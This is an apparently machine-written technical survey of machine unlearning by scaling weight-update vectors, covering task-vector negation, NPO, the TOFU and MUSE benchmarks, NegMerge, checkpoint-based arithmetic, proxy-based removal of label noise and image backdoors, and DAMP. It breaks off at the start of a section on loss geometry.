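# Unlearning by scaling a weight update

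## What is scaled, and how forgetting and utility are measured

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. One family of methods does this by adding a fixed vector to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. Multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number before adding it makes the forgetting stronger or weaker, without further training. The practice has no settled name. Papers call nearly the same calculation task arithmetic, negation, model mixing, parameter extrapolation or model extrapolation.

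Much of the demand for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require the deletion of their personal data, and the EU's AI Act requires model providers to comply with copyright law, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues. Some developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

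### The model that never saw the data

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its loss on a passage is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each true next token, so the loss is low when the model gives those tokens high probability. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. For unlearning, the developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

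A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone has learned nothing from the forget set. Ren and colleagues therefore define unlearning as the search for a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to that of this retrained model. The definition doesn't require the weights to match, since two training runs on the same data with different random seeds end at different weights. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) still uses a model trained on the retain set alone as its reference, under the name "oracle".

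Retraining a large language model often costs millions of dollars, as Huang, Wang and colleagues note in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), and deletion requests keep arriving. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, add that at web scale a developer cannot find all the training samples that contain the information to be removed. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the expense also makes unlearning harder to evaluate, because without a retrained model there is nothing to compare the unlearned one with.

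Researchers get round this by working at a small scale. They fine-tune a pretrained model (train it a little further) on a modest amount of new text, then try to make it forget part of that text. The retrained model is then the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the retain set, which a university laboratory can afford. Nearly all the scores below come from this setup, so they concern knowledge that a model picked up in a few passes at the end of training. Knowledge absorbed from thousands of documents during pretraining may behave differently.

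### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most unlearning runs start from gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set, the opposite of ordinary training, to try to undo what training did there. This loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a forget-set answer's probability grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show on a simple linear classifier that the gradient stays the same size even for an answer the model has already stopped giving, so each step keeps pushing the weights away. In their experiments, language models trained with gradient ascent soon produced gibberish and their utility (how well a model still does on what it should keep) fell to zero, which they call catastrophic collapse.

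Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the unbounded loss with one that cannot fall below zero. NPO minimizes (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over the forget set, where p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, 2r^β/(1 + r^β) with r = p/p₀, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the model forgets. The weight can shrink slowly. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it is still about 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely. As β goes to zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

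Developers usually add a term to either loss to preserve performance on the retain set. Gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss added is called gradient difference.

### A line of models

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of the original model, the one before unlearning, and let d be a vector with one entry for each weight. The models this subject deals with all have the form

θ(α) = θ₀ + αd.

The vector d is the unlearning direction, and the single number α is the scale. A scale of 0 gives the original model, and positive scales move the model towards forgetting.

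In a simple example, a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. The first governs a yes-or-no question from the forget set, which the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w₁)). The second governs the retain set, where the loss is (w₂ − 1)². The original weights are (3, 1) and an unlearning run ends at (1, 1.5), so the direction is d = (−2, 0.5).

| Scale α | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Probability of the true answer on the forget question | Loss on the retain set |
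|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.25) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 0.27 | 1 |

A model never trained on the fact would give the true answer to a yes-or-no question at the chance rate, 0.5. The unlearning run left the rate above 0.5. Scaling the update by 1.5 brings it down to 0.5, with a retain loss of 0.56, and by scale 2 the rate is below chance. Moving past the retrained model's behaviour on the forget set in this way is called over-forgetting.

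In the toy model, training reached scale 1, so d is a trained direction. It equals the weights after an unlearning run minus the weights before it. Scales between 0 and 1 interpolate between these two models, and scales above 1 extrapolate. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses interpolation. It mixes the weights from before and after unlearning to restore performance on data the model should keep, without a new unlearning run.

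A direction can also come from the opposite kind of training. Huang and colleagues first fine-tune the original model to memorize the forget set more thoroughly, which gives weights θ_mem, and then step away from them:

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ₀ − θ_mem).

The unlearning direction here is reversed. It is the negative of the task vector θ_mem − θ₀, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from. The memorizing model is at scale −1. Training never reached a positive scale, so every positive scale is extrapolation, whether 0.1 or 8. A scale of 1 therefore means different things in different papers. On a trained direction, it is a model that researchers optimized to forget and could stop training when the scores looked right, while on a reversed direction it is only a step as long as the memorizing update.

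Methods using both kinds of direction are called "training-free". The scaling needs no training, but the whole method usually does, because getting d usually takes a fine-tuning run. Once d exists, each new scale takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, plus an evaluation of the resulting model. Huang and colleagues consider it an advantage that they compute the forgetting model by subtracting parameters, but the subtraction needs θ_mem, which they train on the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

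### TOFU

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two benchmarks. For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, both models from 2023, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Because the authors do not exist, the models can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning.

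The main forgetting score is based on the truth ratio. For each question, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style, then divide the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the paraphrase, correcting for length. A model that has learned the fact has a low ratio. They compute the ratio for every forget-set question with both the unlearned model and the retrained one, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from one distribution. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. For a Llama-2-7B trained on all the authors and one never trained on the 10 per cent forget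 set, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Forget quality falls when the model forgets too little or too much, because either way the two distributions separate. It also depends on the number of questions, so the same p-value on two splits does not mean equally good forgetting. By the usual formula for the test, with the 40 questions of the smallest forget set, the two curves must differ by about 0.30 at some point before the p-value drops below 0.05. With the 400 questions of the largest, a gap of about 0.10 is enough.

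TOFU's other axis is model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores. These are the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on questions about general world facts. ROUGE-L recall is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean so that one very low score sharply lowers the result even when the others are high. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81.

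ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether an answer is factually correct. One TOFU reference answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." An answer that replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" would still match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, even though it got the only fact in the sentence wrong.

### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. It again fine-tunes models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B for the news and ICLM-7B for the books, each chosen because it was not pretrained on that text. Four of its six criteria recur in work on scaling.

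Verbatim memorization measures how closely the model copies forget-set text. The evaluator gives the model the opening of a passage and compares its continuation with the true one using ROUGE-L, here in a version that balances recall with precision. Knowledge memorization applies the same score to the model's answers to questions about the forget set, and utility applies it to answers about the retain set.

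Privacy leakage concerns whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was ever in the training data. The attack behind it compares forget-set passages with held-out passages of the same kind that the model never saw, using a familiarity score built from each passage's least likely tokens. Its result is an AUC, which here amounts to the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out one. The leakage score is

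(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model,

as a percentage. Zero is the aim, and Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 points of it. A large negative score means that the model has forgotten too little and the passages still look familiar. A large positive score means over-forgetting: the passages look stranger than text the model never read, which gives them away just as surely. The two sides have different lengths. On the news data the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, so the score can fall to −100 and rise to about +113. The published results table contains one slip against this rule, a news score of 109.6 for a method called Who's Harry Potter under the label "under-unlearn"; by the formula it is over-forgetting.

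A leakage score near zero does not by itself show that unlearning worked, because the model may also have lost its utility. Plain gradient ascent on the news data scored 5.2, just outside the accepted band, but its utility was 0.0.

### Extraction strength

Several groups have adopted extraction strength because of ROUGE-L's weakness. For an answer of n tokens, extraction strength is 1 − k/n, where k is the smallest number of tokens from the start of the answer that the model must be given to complete the rest exactly, choosing the most likely token at each step. The score is 1 when the model produces the whole answer from the question alone, and near 0 when it must be given almost all of the answer. A model can score low even if it reproduces nearly the whole answer. If it gets only token 19 of a 20-token answer wrong, it must be given the first 19 tokens, and its score is 0.05.

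Extraction strength has nevertheless done well in tests of the metrics themselves. Wang and colleagues attacked unlearned versions of Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B with jailbreak prompts and relearning (a little further training that brings forgotten knowledge back), among other methods, and compared each metric's scores before and after the attack. Extraction strength was the most consistent overall. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built 30 models that had learned a TOFU forget set and 30 that had not, all from Llama-3.2 1B, and measured how well each metric distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Extraction strength scored 0.92 and ROUGE 0.79. The truth ratio scored slightly higher, at 0.95, but was less stable when they retrained the models on the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* also defines the truth ratio so that a high value means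 more knowledge, the reverse of the TOFU definition, so truth ratios from the two papers should not be compared directly.

### Which scores should match the retrained model

The retrained model's scores show why zero is often the wrong target. The TOFU rows below come from Huang and colleagues, and the MUSE rows come from Lee and colleagues. All rows are for Llama-2-7B.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | Aim |
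|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | High |
| TOFU model utility | 0.635 | 0.627 | High |
| TOFU ROUGE-L, forget set | 0.985 | 0.408 | Match the retrained model |
| MUSE News verbatim memorization | 58.4 | 20.8 | Match the retrained model |
| MUSE News knowledge memorization | 63.9 | 33.1 | Match the retrained model |
| MUSE News privacy leakage | −99.8 | 0.0 | Near zero |
| MUSE News utility | 55.2 | 55.0 | High |

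A model that never read about the fictitious authors still scores 0.41 on them because of stock phrasing and lucky guesses. Reducing that score to zero therefore removes more than what the model learned from the forget set. Forget quality and privacy leakage already include a comparison with the retrained model, so they can be interpreted directly.

Papers are inconsistent about whether an unlearned model's memorization scores should match a retrained model's or simply be low. Lee and colleagues state that the two models should score about the same on any metric, but then credit methods that drive memorization far below the retrained model's level. Wang and colleagues exclude every metric that needs a retrained model, as too hard to compute, and want extraction strength to be low on the forget set and high elsewhere. The choice matters when an update is scaled, because a large enough multiple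 of almost any vector ruins the model and makes its memorization scores very low. If lower is always better, only the loss of utility limits the scale, whereas a target set by the retrained model also penalizes scaling that pushes memorization below that target.

For privacy, the right aim is to match the retrained model. When Dorna and colleagues compared methods on TOFU, the retrained model scored 0.31 on their forgetting scale. Gradient difference scored 0.97 on that scale but only 0.003 out of 1 for privacy, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.32 and 0.63. For hazardous knowledge, the usual benchmark is WMDP, which tests off-the-shelf models with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. These models have no retrained counterpart to match, and the developer wants them to be useless to an attacker, so low accuracy is the sensible target. Accuracy should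 fall only to the rate of guessing, though, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still be able to identify it.

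## How to obtain an unlearning direction

The weight update from a finished unlearning run is an unlearning direction, and later sections describe scaling such updates up or down. The methods below build a direction without training the original model to forget. Most train a model on the unwanted data and then reverse the weight change. One computes the edit from the network's internal activations, without training the network.

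### Fine-tune on the forget set, then reverse

The reversed direction goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022). Huang and colleagues' version adds a retain penalty to the memorizing run, while the original uses only the ordinary loss on the forget set. With θ_f for the fine-tuned weights, the edited model is

θ(α) = θ₀ − α(θ_f − θ₀).

This takes the original weights, the forget set and enough compute for one fine-tune. The developer also needs some other data to choose α.

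In the best-known example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the 2019 language model GPT-2 Large on online comments rated above 0.8 for toxicity. The share of its outputs that a classifier flagged as toxic rose from 4.8 to 57 per cent. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered the share to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, toxic outputs fell from 37 to 25 in a thousand, but using a random vector instead reduced them to 32, so sampling noise could account for much of the difference.

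For images, they used CLIP, a family of models from 2021 that classify pictures by matching them to text descriptions. They made CLIP forget eight recognition tasks, one at a time, and measured utility as accuracy on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. These are the averages for the largest model, ViT-L/14.

| Model | Accuracy on the task to forget (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
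|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent on the task | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Random vector subtracted | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |

A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but removed almost none of the target skill. The forgetting therefore depends on the vector's direction and is not just a side effect of disturbing the weights.

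To choose the scale, Ilharco and colleagues tried every multiple of 0.05 from 0 to 1 and took the highest at which the model kept at least 95 per cent of its original ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2 they took the highest scale that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. Both rules limit the damage to other abilities but not the amount of forgetting. That suits a developer who wants a skill gone, but it can push accuracy below chance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, the chosen scale left accuracy at 2.7 per cent, when guessing would give about 10.

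The comparison with gradient ascent is less favourable to reversal than the table suggests. Ilharco and colleagues tuned the scale of the task vector but reported gradient ascent only at the end of training. In an appendix, they interpolated between the original model and the gradient-ascent model, and some of those mixtures had better trade-offs than the reversed task vectors. Much of reversal's apparent advantage therefore came from tuning the scale.

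Reversal also works badly when the model already performs well on the forget set. Across the image tasks, subtracting the vector removed more accuracy when fine-tuning had added more. Fine-tuning on celebrity faces improved recognition only slightly, and subtracting that vector reduced it relatively little. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain leaves the direction of improvement, and therefore its opposite, poorly defined. For such cases they recommend a gradient-ascent vector. This limitation is a problem for unlearning because a model that has trained on the forget set for several passes gains little from further fine-tuning on it.

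"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also found that a task vector gets close to its final direction early in fine-tuning. Vectors taken after a few hundred steps worked nearly as well as those taken at the end, so stopping early can save compute. Lower learning rates gave better vectors. The paper measured these effects by adding vectors to teach skills, so they may not carry over exactly to subtraction. A vector can be applied only to a model with the same architecture, and in all the paper's experiments the models shared a pretrained starting point.

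The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* still presents negation as a way to remove a behaviour without an explicit unlearning procedure. But it warns that weight space is highly nonlinear and that combined vectors can have effects the arithmetic does not predict. *Unmerge* (2026), a newer method, needs no separately trained forget model.

### Keep only the changes that several fine-tunes share

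A single fine-tune does not reliably give a good unlearning direction. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, fine-tuned CLIP on the same forget data with different learning rates, data augmentation and other settings. Accuracy on the forget set after subtracting the update varied by up to 15 percentage points. The usual response is to fine-tune many times, test each update at about 20 scales, and keep the best, which takes 600 evaluations for 30 updates.

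NegMerge uses all the vectors at once. For each weight, it checks whether every fine-tune moved that weight in the same direction. If so, it keeps the average change, and otherwise it sets the change to zero:

τ_merged = (1/n) Σ τ_k ⊙ m,

where n is the number of fine-tunes, τ_k is the task vector from the k-th one, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m is 1 where all n signs agree and 0 elsewhere. If three fine-tunes change a weight by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the merged vector contains 0.02. If they change it by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, it contains 0. The unlearning direction is −τ_merged, and only this one vector needs a sweep, so 20 evaluations replace the 600.

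Kim and colleagues conjecture that the forget set causes the changes on which all runs agree, and that the training settings cause the rest. They tested this by subtracting only the changes on which the runs disagreed. On a data set of car models, with ImageNet accuracy held near 60 per cent, this left forget accuracy at 40.2 per cent. Forget accuracy was 31.7 per cent when they subtracted the average of all the changes, and 27.4 per cent when they subtracted only the agreed changes. The order was the same on two other data sets.

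With 30 fine-tunes, between 7 and 10 per cent of the weights changed. If the signs of the fine-tunes' changes to a weight were independent coin tosses, all 30 would agree for about two weights in a billion, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. It could still come from things the runs share besides the forget set, such as the starting model.

NegMerge improves modestly on a carefully chosen single vector. On CLIP ViT-B/32, average forget accuracy over eight tasks was 20.8 per cent with NegMerge and 23.6 with the best single vector. Changing the fine-tuning procedure reduced forget accuracy far more. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network around its original weights, forget accuracy was 8.9 per cent with the best single vector and 8.0 with merging. They lacked the compute to run that version on the largest CLIP model.

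A second experiment used a retrained model as the target. Kim and colleagues made ResNet-18, a small image classifier, forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They scored each method by its average distance from the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the result of a membership attack, an attempt to infer whether an image was in the training data. NegMerge was 1.07 points away on average, and the best single vector was 1.62. The single vector was closer on forget-set accuracy, with 94.9 per cent compared with 96.6 for NegMerge and 94.8 for the retrained model.

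Kim and colleagues claim that their method requires no additional training, but this is true only if the developer would have trained the 10 to 30 models anyway. A developer who has none of these models should probably stop at around ten, because forget accuracy on the car data fell from 30.5 per cent with five vectors to 26.6 with ten, but was 27.4 with thirty. Their main experiments are all on image models, so the benefit for language models is uncertain.

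### Start from a checkpoint that predates the forget data

If the trouble with reversal is that the original model already knows the forget set, an earlier copy of the model may give a better vector. Developers save such checkpoints during training in case a run fails. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, fine-tune a checkpoint from before the model met the forget data, and apply the reversed change to the final model. With θ_c for the checkpoint and θ_cf for the checkpoint after fine-tuning on the forget set, their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), gives

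θ(α) = θ₀ − α(θ_cf − θ_c).

When a retain set is available, they also fine-tune the checkpoint on retain data, which gives θ_cr, and add part of that change:

θ = θ₀ − α(θ_cf − θ_c) + γ(θ_cr − θ_c).

On TOFU, the retain sample is no larger than the forget set, so the amount of training depends on the size of the forget set. Training each vector took five passes over its data. The second vector adds a second coefficient to tune, so the search is over a grid of α and γ values instead of over a single coefficient.

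For their main tests, they took OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, after about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They trained it on each benchmark's data and built vectors from five checkpoints of different ages. The benchmarks were TOFU and MUSE, described in the previous section, and RESTOR, which trains a model on false statements about real people and things. In RESTOR, unlearning should bring back the answers the model gave before this training.

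For TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the closest match to each answer from the true answer, several false ones and a retrained model's answer. The recovery score is the share of forget-set answers matched to the retrained model's answer. The retention score is the share of retain-set answers matched to either the true answer or the retrained model's. GPT-4o made the same choice as a human in 96 per cent of 200 cases.

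| Model that supplied the vector | TOFU recovery | TOFU retention | RESTOR accuracy (%) | MUSE Books privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.31 | 0.64 | 45.7 | 56.4 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 0.40 | 0.85 | 46.2 | 74.1 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 0.44 | 0.85 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 0.45 | 0.83 | 47.6 | 23.5 |
| Checkpoint just before the benchmark data | 0.42 | 0.82 | 47.8 | 14.7 |
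| The original model (plain reversal) | 0.26 | 0.82 | 38.5 | −84.3 |
| *Retrained model, for comparison* | *0.99* | *1.00* | *49.8* | *0.0* |

On TOFU, a checkpoint a few hundred billion tokens old worked as well as the newest one, but the vector from a checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens old damaged what the model should have kept. The checkpoint's age mattered less on RESTOR, where false statements had lowered accuracy from 49.8 to 37.6 per cent. Even the oldest checkpoint recovered two thirds of that loss, compared with 7 per cent for plain reversal. Rezaei and colleagues think that misinformation changes the weights in a distinctive way that an old checkpoint can still reproduce.

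Privacy leakage improved most with a newer checkpoint, but all five values were still outside the 5-point band, on the side of over-forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from the pretrained model scored −1.4, which is inside the band.

RESTOR is an easy test for the newest checkpoint. The model learned only the false documents after that checkpoint, so the vector from that checkpoint should nearly equal the update it is meant to cancel. Subtracting the vector at a scale of 1 takes the model most of the way back to the checkpoint, which the developer already had. The older checkpoints are a better test, and so is TOFU, where the model learned about the authors to keep and the authors to forget in the same run.

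TOFU's own forget quality metric gives less consistent results. On Llama-3.2-1B with the largest forget set, plain reversal scored 0.86 and MSA scored at best 0.28, but plain reversal's higher score came with a retention score of 0.46, compared with at least 0.85 for MSA. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain reversal scored 0.02, and MSA scored 0.64 or 0.04 depending on the checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues found the metric too sensitive for clear comparisons and reported it in an appendix.

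The checkpoint must come from before the model was first trained on the data to be unlearned. In a test of this requirement, Llama-3.2-1B was trained on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, and then on TOFU again. Vectors from two checkpoints that had never been trained on TOFU gave forget qualities of 0.37 and 0.64. Vectors from three later checkpoints, all trained on TOFU, gave forget qualities below 0.0001. A developer therefore needs to keep both the checkpoints and a record of when each document first entered training.

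Old checkpoints do not help every method. When Rezaei and colleagues ran NPO on an earlier checkpoint of the 1B model and applied the resulting update to the final model, retention fell from 0.92 to 0.71 or lower. If a model has never seen the forget set, a forgetting loss probably pushes its weights in directions that have little to do with that data.

### Subtract two fine-tunes with opposite aims

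Fine-tuning on any data set changes more than the knowledge in it. The model also picks up the format of the answers, their length and their tone, and a reversed vector pushes against all of these. Subtracting one fine-tune from another can cancel what the two have in common. Let θ₋ be the model fine-tuned on the unwanted behaviour and θ₊ the same model fine-tuned on its opposite. The direction is

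d = θ₊ − θ₋.

This construction is called weight steering. It requires two fine-tunes and two data sets that differ only in the behaviour in question. Any other difference ends up in the vector. For instance, if the toxic examples are short and the polite ones are long, scaling d up will also make the answers longer.

MSA with a retain vector reduces to a single scaled update when α and γ are equal. The checkpoint weights cancel and the formula becomes θ₀ + α(θ_cr − θ_cf), where the update is the difference between a retain fine-tune and a forget fine-tune. Rezaei and colleagues tuned α and γ separately, so their results do not show how well the method works when the two are equal.

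Ilharco and colleagues tested the two halves of such a contrast separately for toxicity. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on non-toxic comments lowered toxic outputs to 1.8 per cent and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtracting the weight update learned from toxic comments gave fewer toxic outputs and lower perplexity than this, so in that case most of the benefit came from the unwanted examples.

The method suits behaviours that have an opposite, but a fact about a private person has no opposite. Fine-tuning θ₊ on false answers would teach the model those answers, and fine-tuning it on refusals would teach it to refuse. A model retrained without the fact would have no particular tendency to do either. For facts, ordinary retain data in the same format is safer as the second fine-tuning set.

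### Use a proxy when the original data is gone

Sometimes a developer discovers a fault in a model after the training data is no longer available. The labels may have been wrong, or an attacker may have planted a backdoor, an input pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) recreate the fault on new data. They collect a small set of similar images, corrupt it in the same way, fine-tune the faulty model on it, and subtract a multiple of the resulting weight change. The formula is the same as for plain reversal, except that this proxy set replaces the forget set.

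They also choose the scale without clean data. For a backdoor, they take the smallest scale at which the trigger works on at most 1 per cent of the proxy images. Wrong labels have no trigger to test, so for those they count how often the model predicts the same class for an image and its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. They pick the scale with the most agreement, after a penalty for models that use too few classes, because a model that predicted the same class for every image would otherwise get a perfect score.

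A CLIP model trained on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the labels randomly wrong reached 51.9 per cent accuracy on clean test images. Subtracting the proxy vector raised accuracy to 91.8 per cent, compared with 98.4 per cent for a model trained only on the clean part of the data. Subtracting a random vector with the same length in each layer left accuracy at 52.0 per cent. The proxy set was 2 per cent of the original training set, held out before training, so subtracting the vector cannot work by reversing the model's memory of particular images.

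Repairing models with the proxy vector removed backdoors almost completely. Mozafari and colleagues score each model by multiplying its clean accuracy by the share of triggered images on which the attack fails. CLIP models repaired with the proxy vector averaged 90.3 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for models trained without the poisoned images. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images scored zero because the trigger still worked.

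The backdoor result seems to conflict with the rule that reversal fails on what a model already does well, because the trigger worked essentially every time before the proxy fine-tune. Reversal may have worked here because the backdoor is so regular. Every poisoned image has the same white patch and target class, so all the proxy examples change the weights in the same direction, whereas facts about 20 different authors share no such pattern.

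The method depends on pretraining. In a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent wrong labels, it raised accuracy only from 60.0 to 65.8 per cent, compared with 87.4 per cent for training on clean data. Moving the same network's weights by a random vector of the same size reduced accuracy to 9.9 per cent, which is about chance. Weights without pretraining seem to tolerate much less movement in any direction.

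The developer must also guess the fault correctly. On Clothing1M, a dataset of shop photographs with naturally occurring label errors, Mozafari and colleagues did not know the real error pattern, so they used random wrong labels instead. Accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6 per cent, so that is the better option for anyone able to label a thousand images.

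Although a proxy can reproduce a kind of error, it cannot replace one person's records, which are what a privacy request concerns. Corrective unlearning of this sort also does not guarantee anything about individual training examples.

### Compute the edit without training the network

For image classifiers, a developer can calculate the weight change directly. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) introduces DAMP, a method that removes whole classes from a network this way. DAMP divides the network into five stages and treats each as follows.

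1. Run labelled examples through the original network and record the inputs to the next layer. Average them within each class, which gives one mean vector per class.
2. Take the mean of a class to be forgotten and subtract the part that some weighted sum of the retained classes' means can reproduce. The remainder points towards what is specific to the forgotten class.
3. Repeat for every class to be forgotten, and turn the remainders into perpendicular vectors of length 1. These are the columns of a matrix Q.
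4. Replace the next layer's weight matrix W with W(I − cQQᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and c is a strength between 0 and 1.

The last step multiplies the layer's response to the forgotten class's own features by 1 − c, so at c = 1 the layer no longer responds to them. The layer's response to anything perpendicular to Q doesn't change.

Hatami and colleagues set the strength for each stage of the network by training a simple classifier there to separate forgotten from retained classes. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the strength is max(0, 2a − 1) multiplied by the stage's number divided by the total number of stages. At the third of five stages, an accuracy of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Early stages, which detect edges and textures that all classes use, therefore change least.

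The edit fits the line of models from the previous section. For each layer, the unlearning direction is −cWQQᵀ, and DAMP is the model at scale 1. At scale α, the layer's response to the forgotten features is 1 − αc times the original. The response reaches zero at α = 1/c and changes sign beyond that, so evidence for the class would count as evidence against it. Few other directions have such a clear upper limit on α. But the limit differs between layers, so a single α large enough to remove the response in an early stage would reverse it in a late one.

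Hatami and colleagues varied the projection strength and found, as expected, that weak projection left the model able to recognize the forgotten class, while strong projection reduced performance on the other classes. Their stage-by-stage rule reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero without the losses caused by the stronger settings.

When DAMP was used to make a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell from 75.6 per cent to 0. Accuracy on the other classes was 86.2 per cent, compared with 86.0 for a retrained model. These figures are weak evidence of unlearning, since blocking that class from the network's output gives 0 and 86.8. The case for DAMP depends more on the network's internal representations, which were closer to the retrained model's than those produced by several other methods.

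DAMP's worst result came from a five-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After the network forgot ten classes (5 per cent) at once, its accuracy on the others fell from 54.8 to 34.7 per cent. ResNet-18 lost about one percentage point on the same task. DAMP assumes that an average describes each class well and that classes are roughly linearly separable, and a small network may not keep ten classes distinct enough to meet those assumptions. It also needs labelled examples of every class, including those to be kept. Books and biographies in a forget set are not grouped into classes with a mean, so DAMP cannot be applied directly to most unlearning requests for language models.

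### Matching the method to the materials

The choice depends mostly on what the developer still has. "Original model" here includes access to its weights, which every method requires.

| Available data and checkpoints | Training needed | Source of the direction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, forget set, preferably a retain set | One unlearning run | Final weights minus original weights | Gradient ascent can ruin the model before anyone scales the update |
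| Original model and forget set | One fine-tune | Plain reversal | A weak direction if the model already knows the data well |
| Original model and forget set | About ten fine-tunes or more | Agreed changes only, as in NegMerge | A small gain for the cost, tested mainly on image models |
| Forget set and a checkpoint from before the model saw it | One fine-tune, or two with a retain set | Model State Arithmetic | Damage to retained knowledge if the checkpoint is very old |
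| Two matched data sets with opposite behaviour | Two fine-tunes | The difference between them | Accidental differences between the data sets enter the vector |
| No original data, but a known type of fault | One fine-tune on a proxy | Reversal of the proxy update | Poor results if the guess about the fault is wrong or the model lacks pretraining |
| Labelled examples of all classes in an image classifier | None, apart from a simple classifier at each stage | Closed-form projection, as in DAMP | Damage to other classes when a small network must forget many at once |

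## What the geometry of the update predicts

Once a developer has a vector d, they still have to choose the scale α. Its effect on forgetting and damage depends on the shapes of the forget loss and the retain loss along the line θ₀ + αd. Near the original model, the slope and curvature of each loss are enough to explain why some directions can be scaled up a lot without much damage and others can't.

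### Slope and curvature

The gradient of a loss has one entry for each weight, equal to the rate at which the loss rises when that weight alone increases. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss at θ₀. The slope of the forget loss along d is g_f·d, which is found by multiplying each entry of g_f by the matching entry of d and adding the results. If this slope is 2, a scale of 0.01 raises the forget loss by about 0.02.

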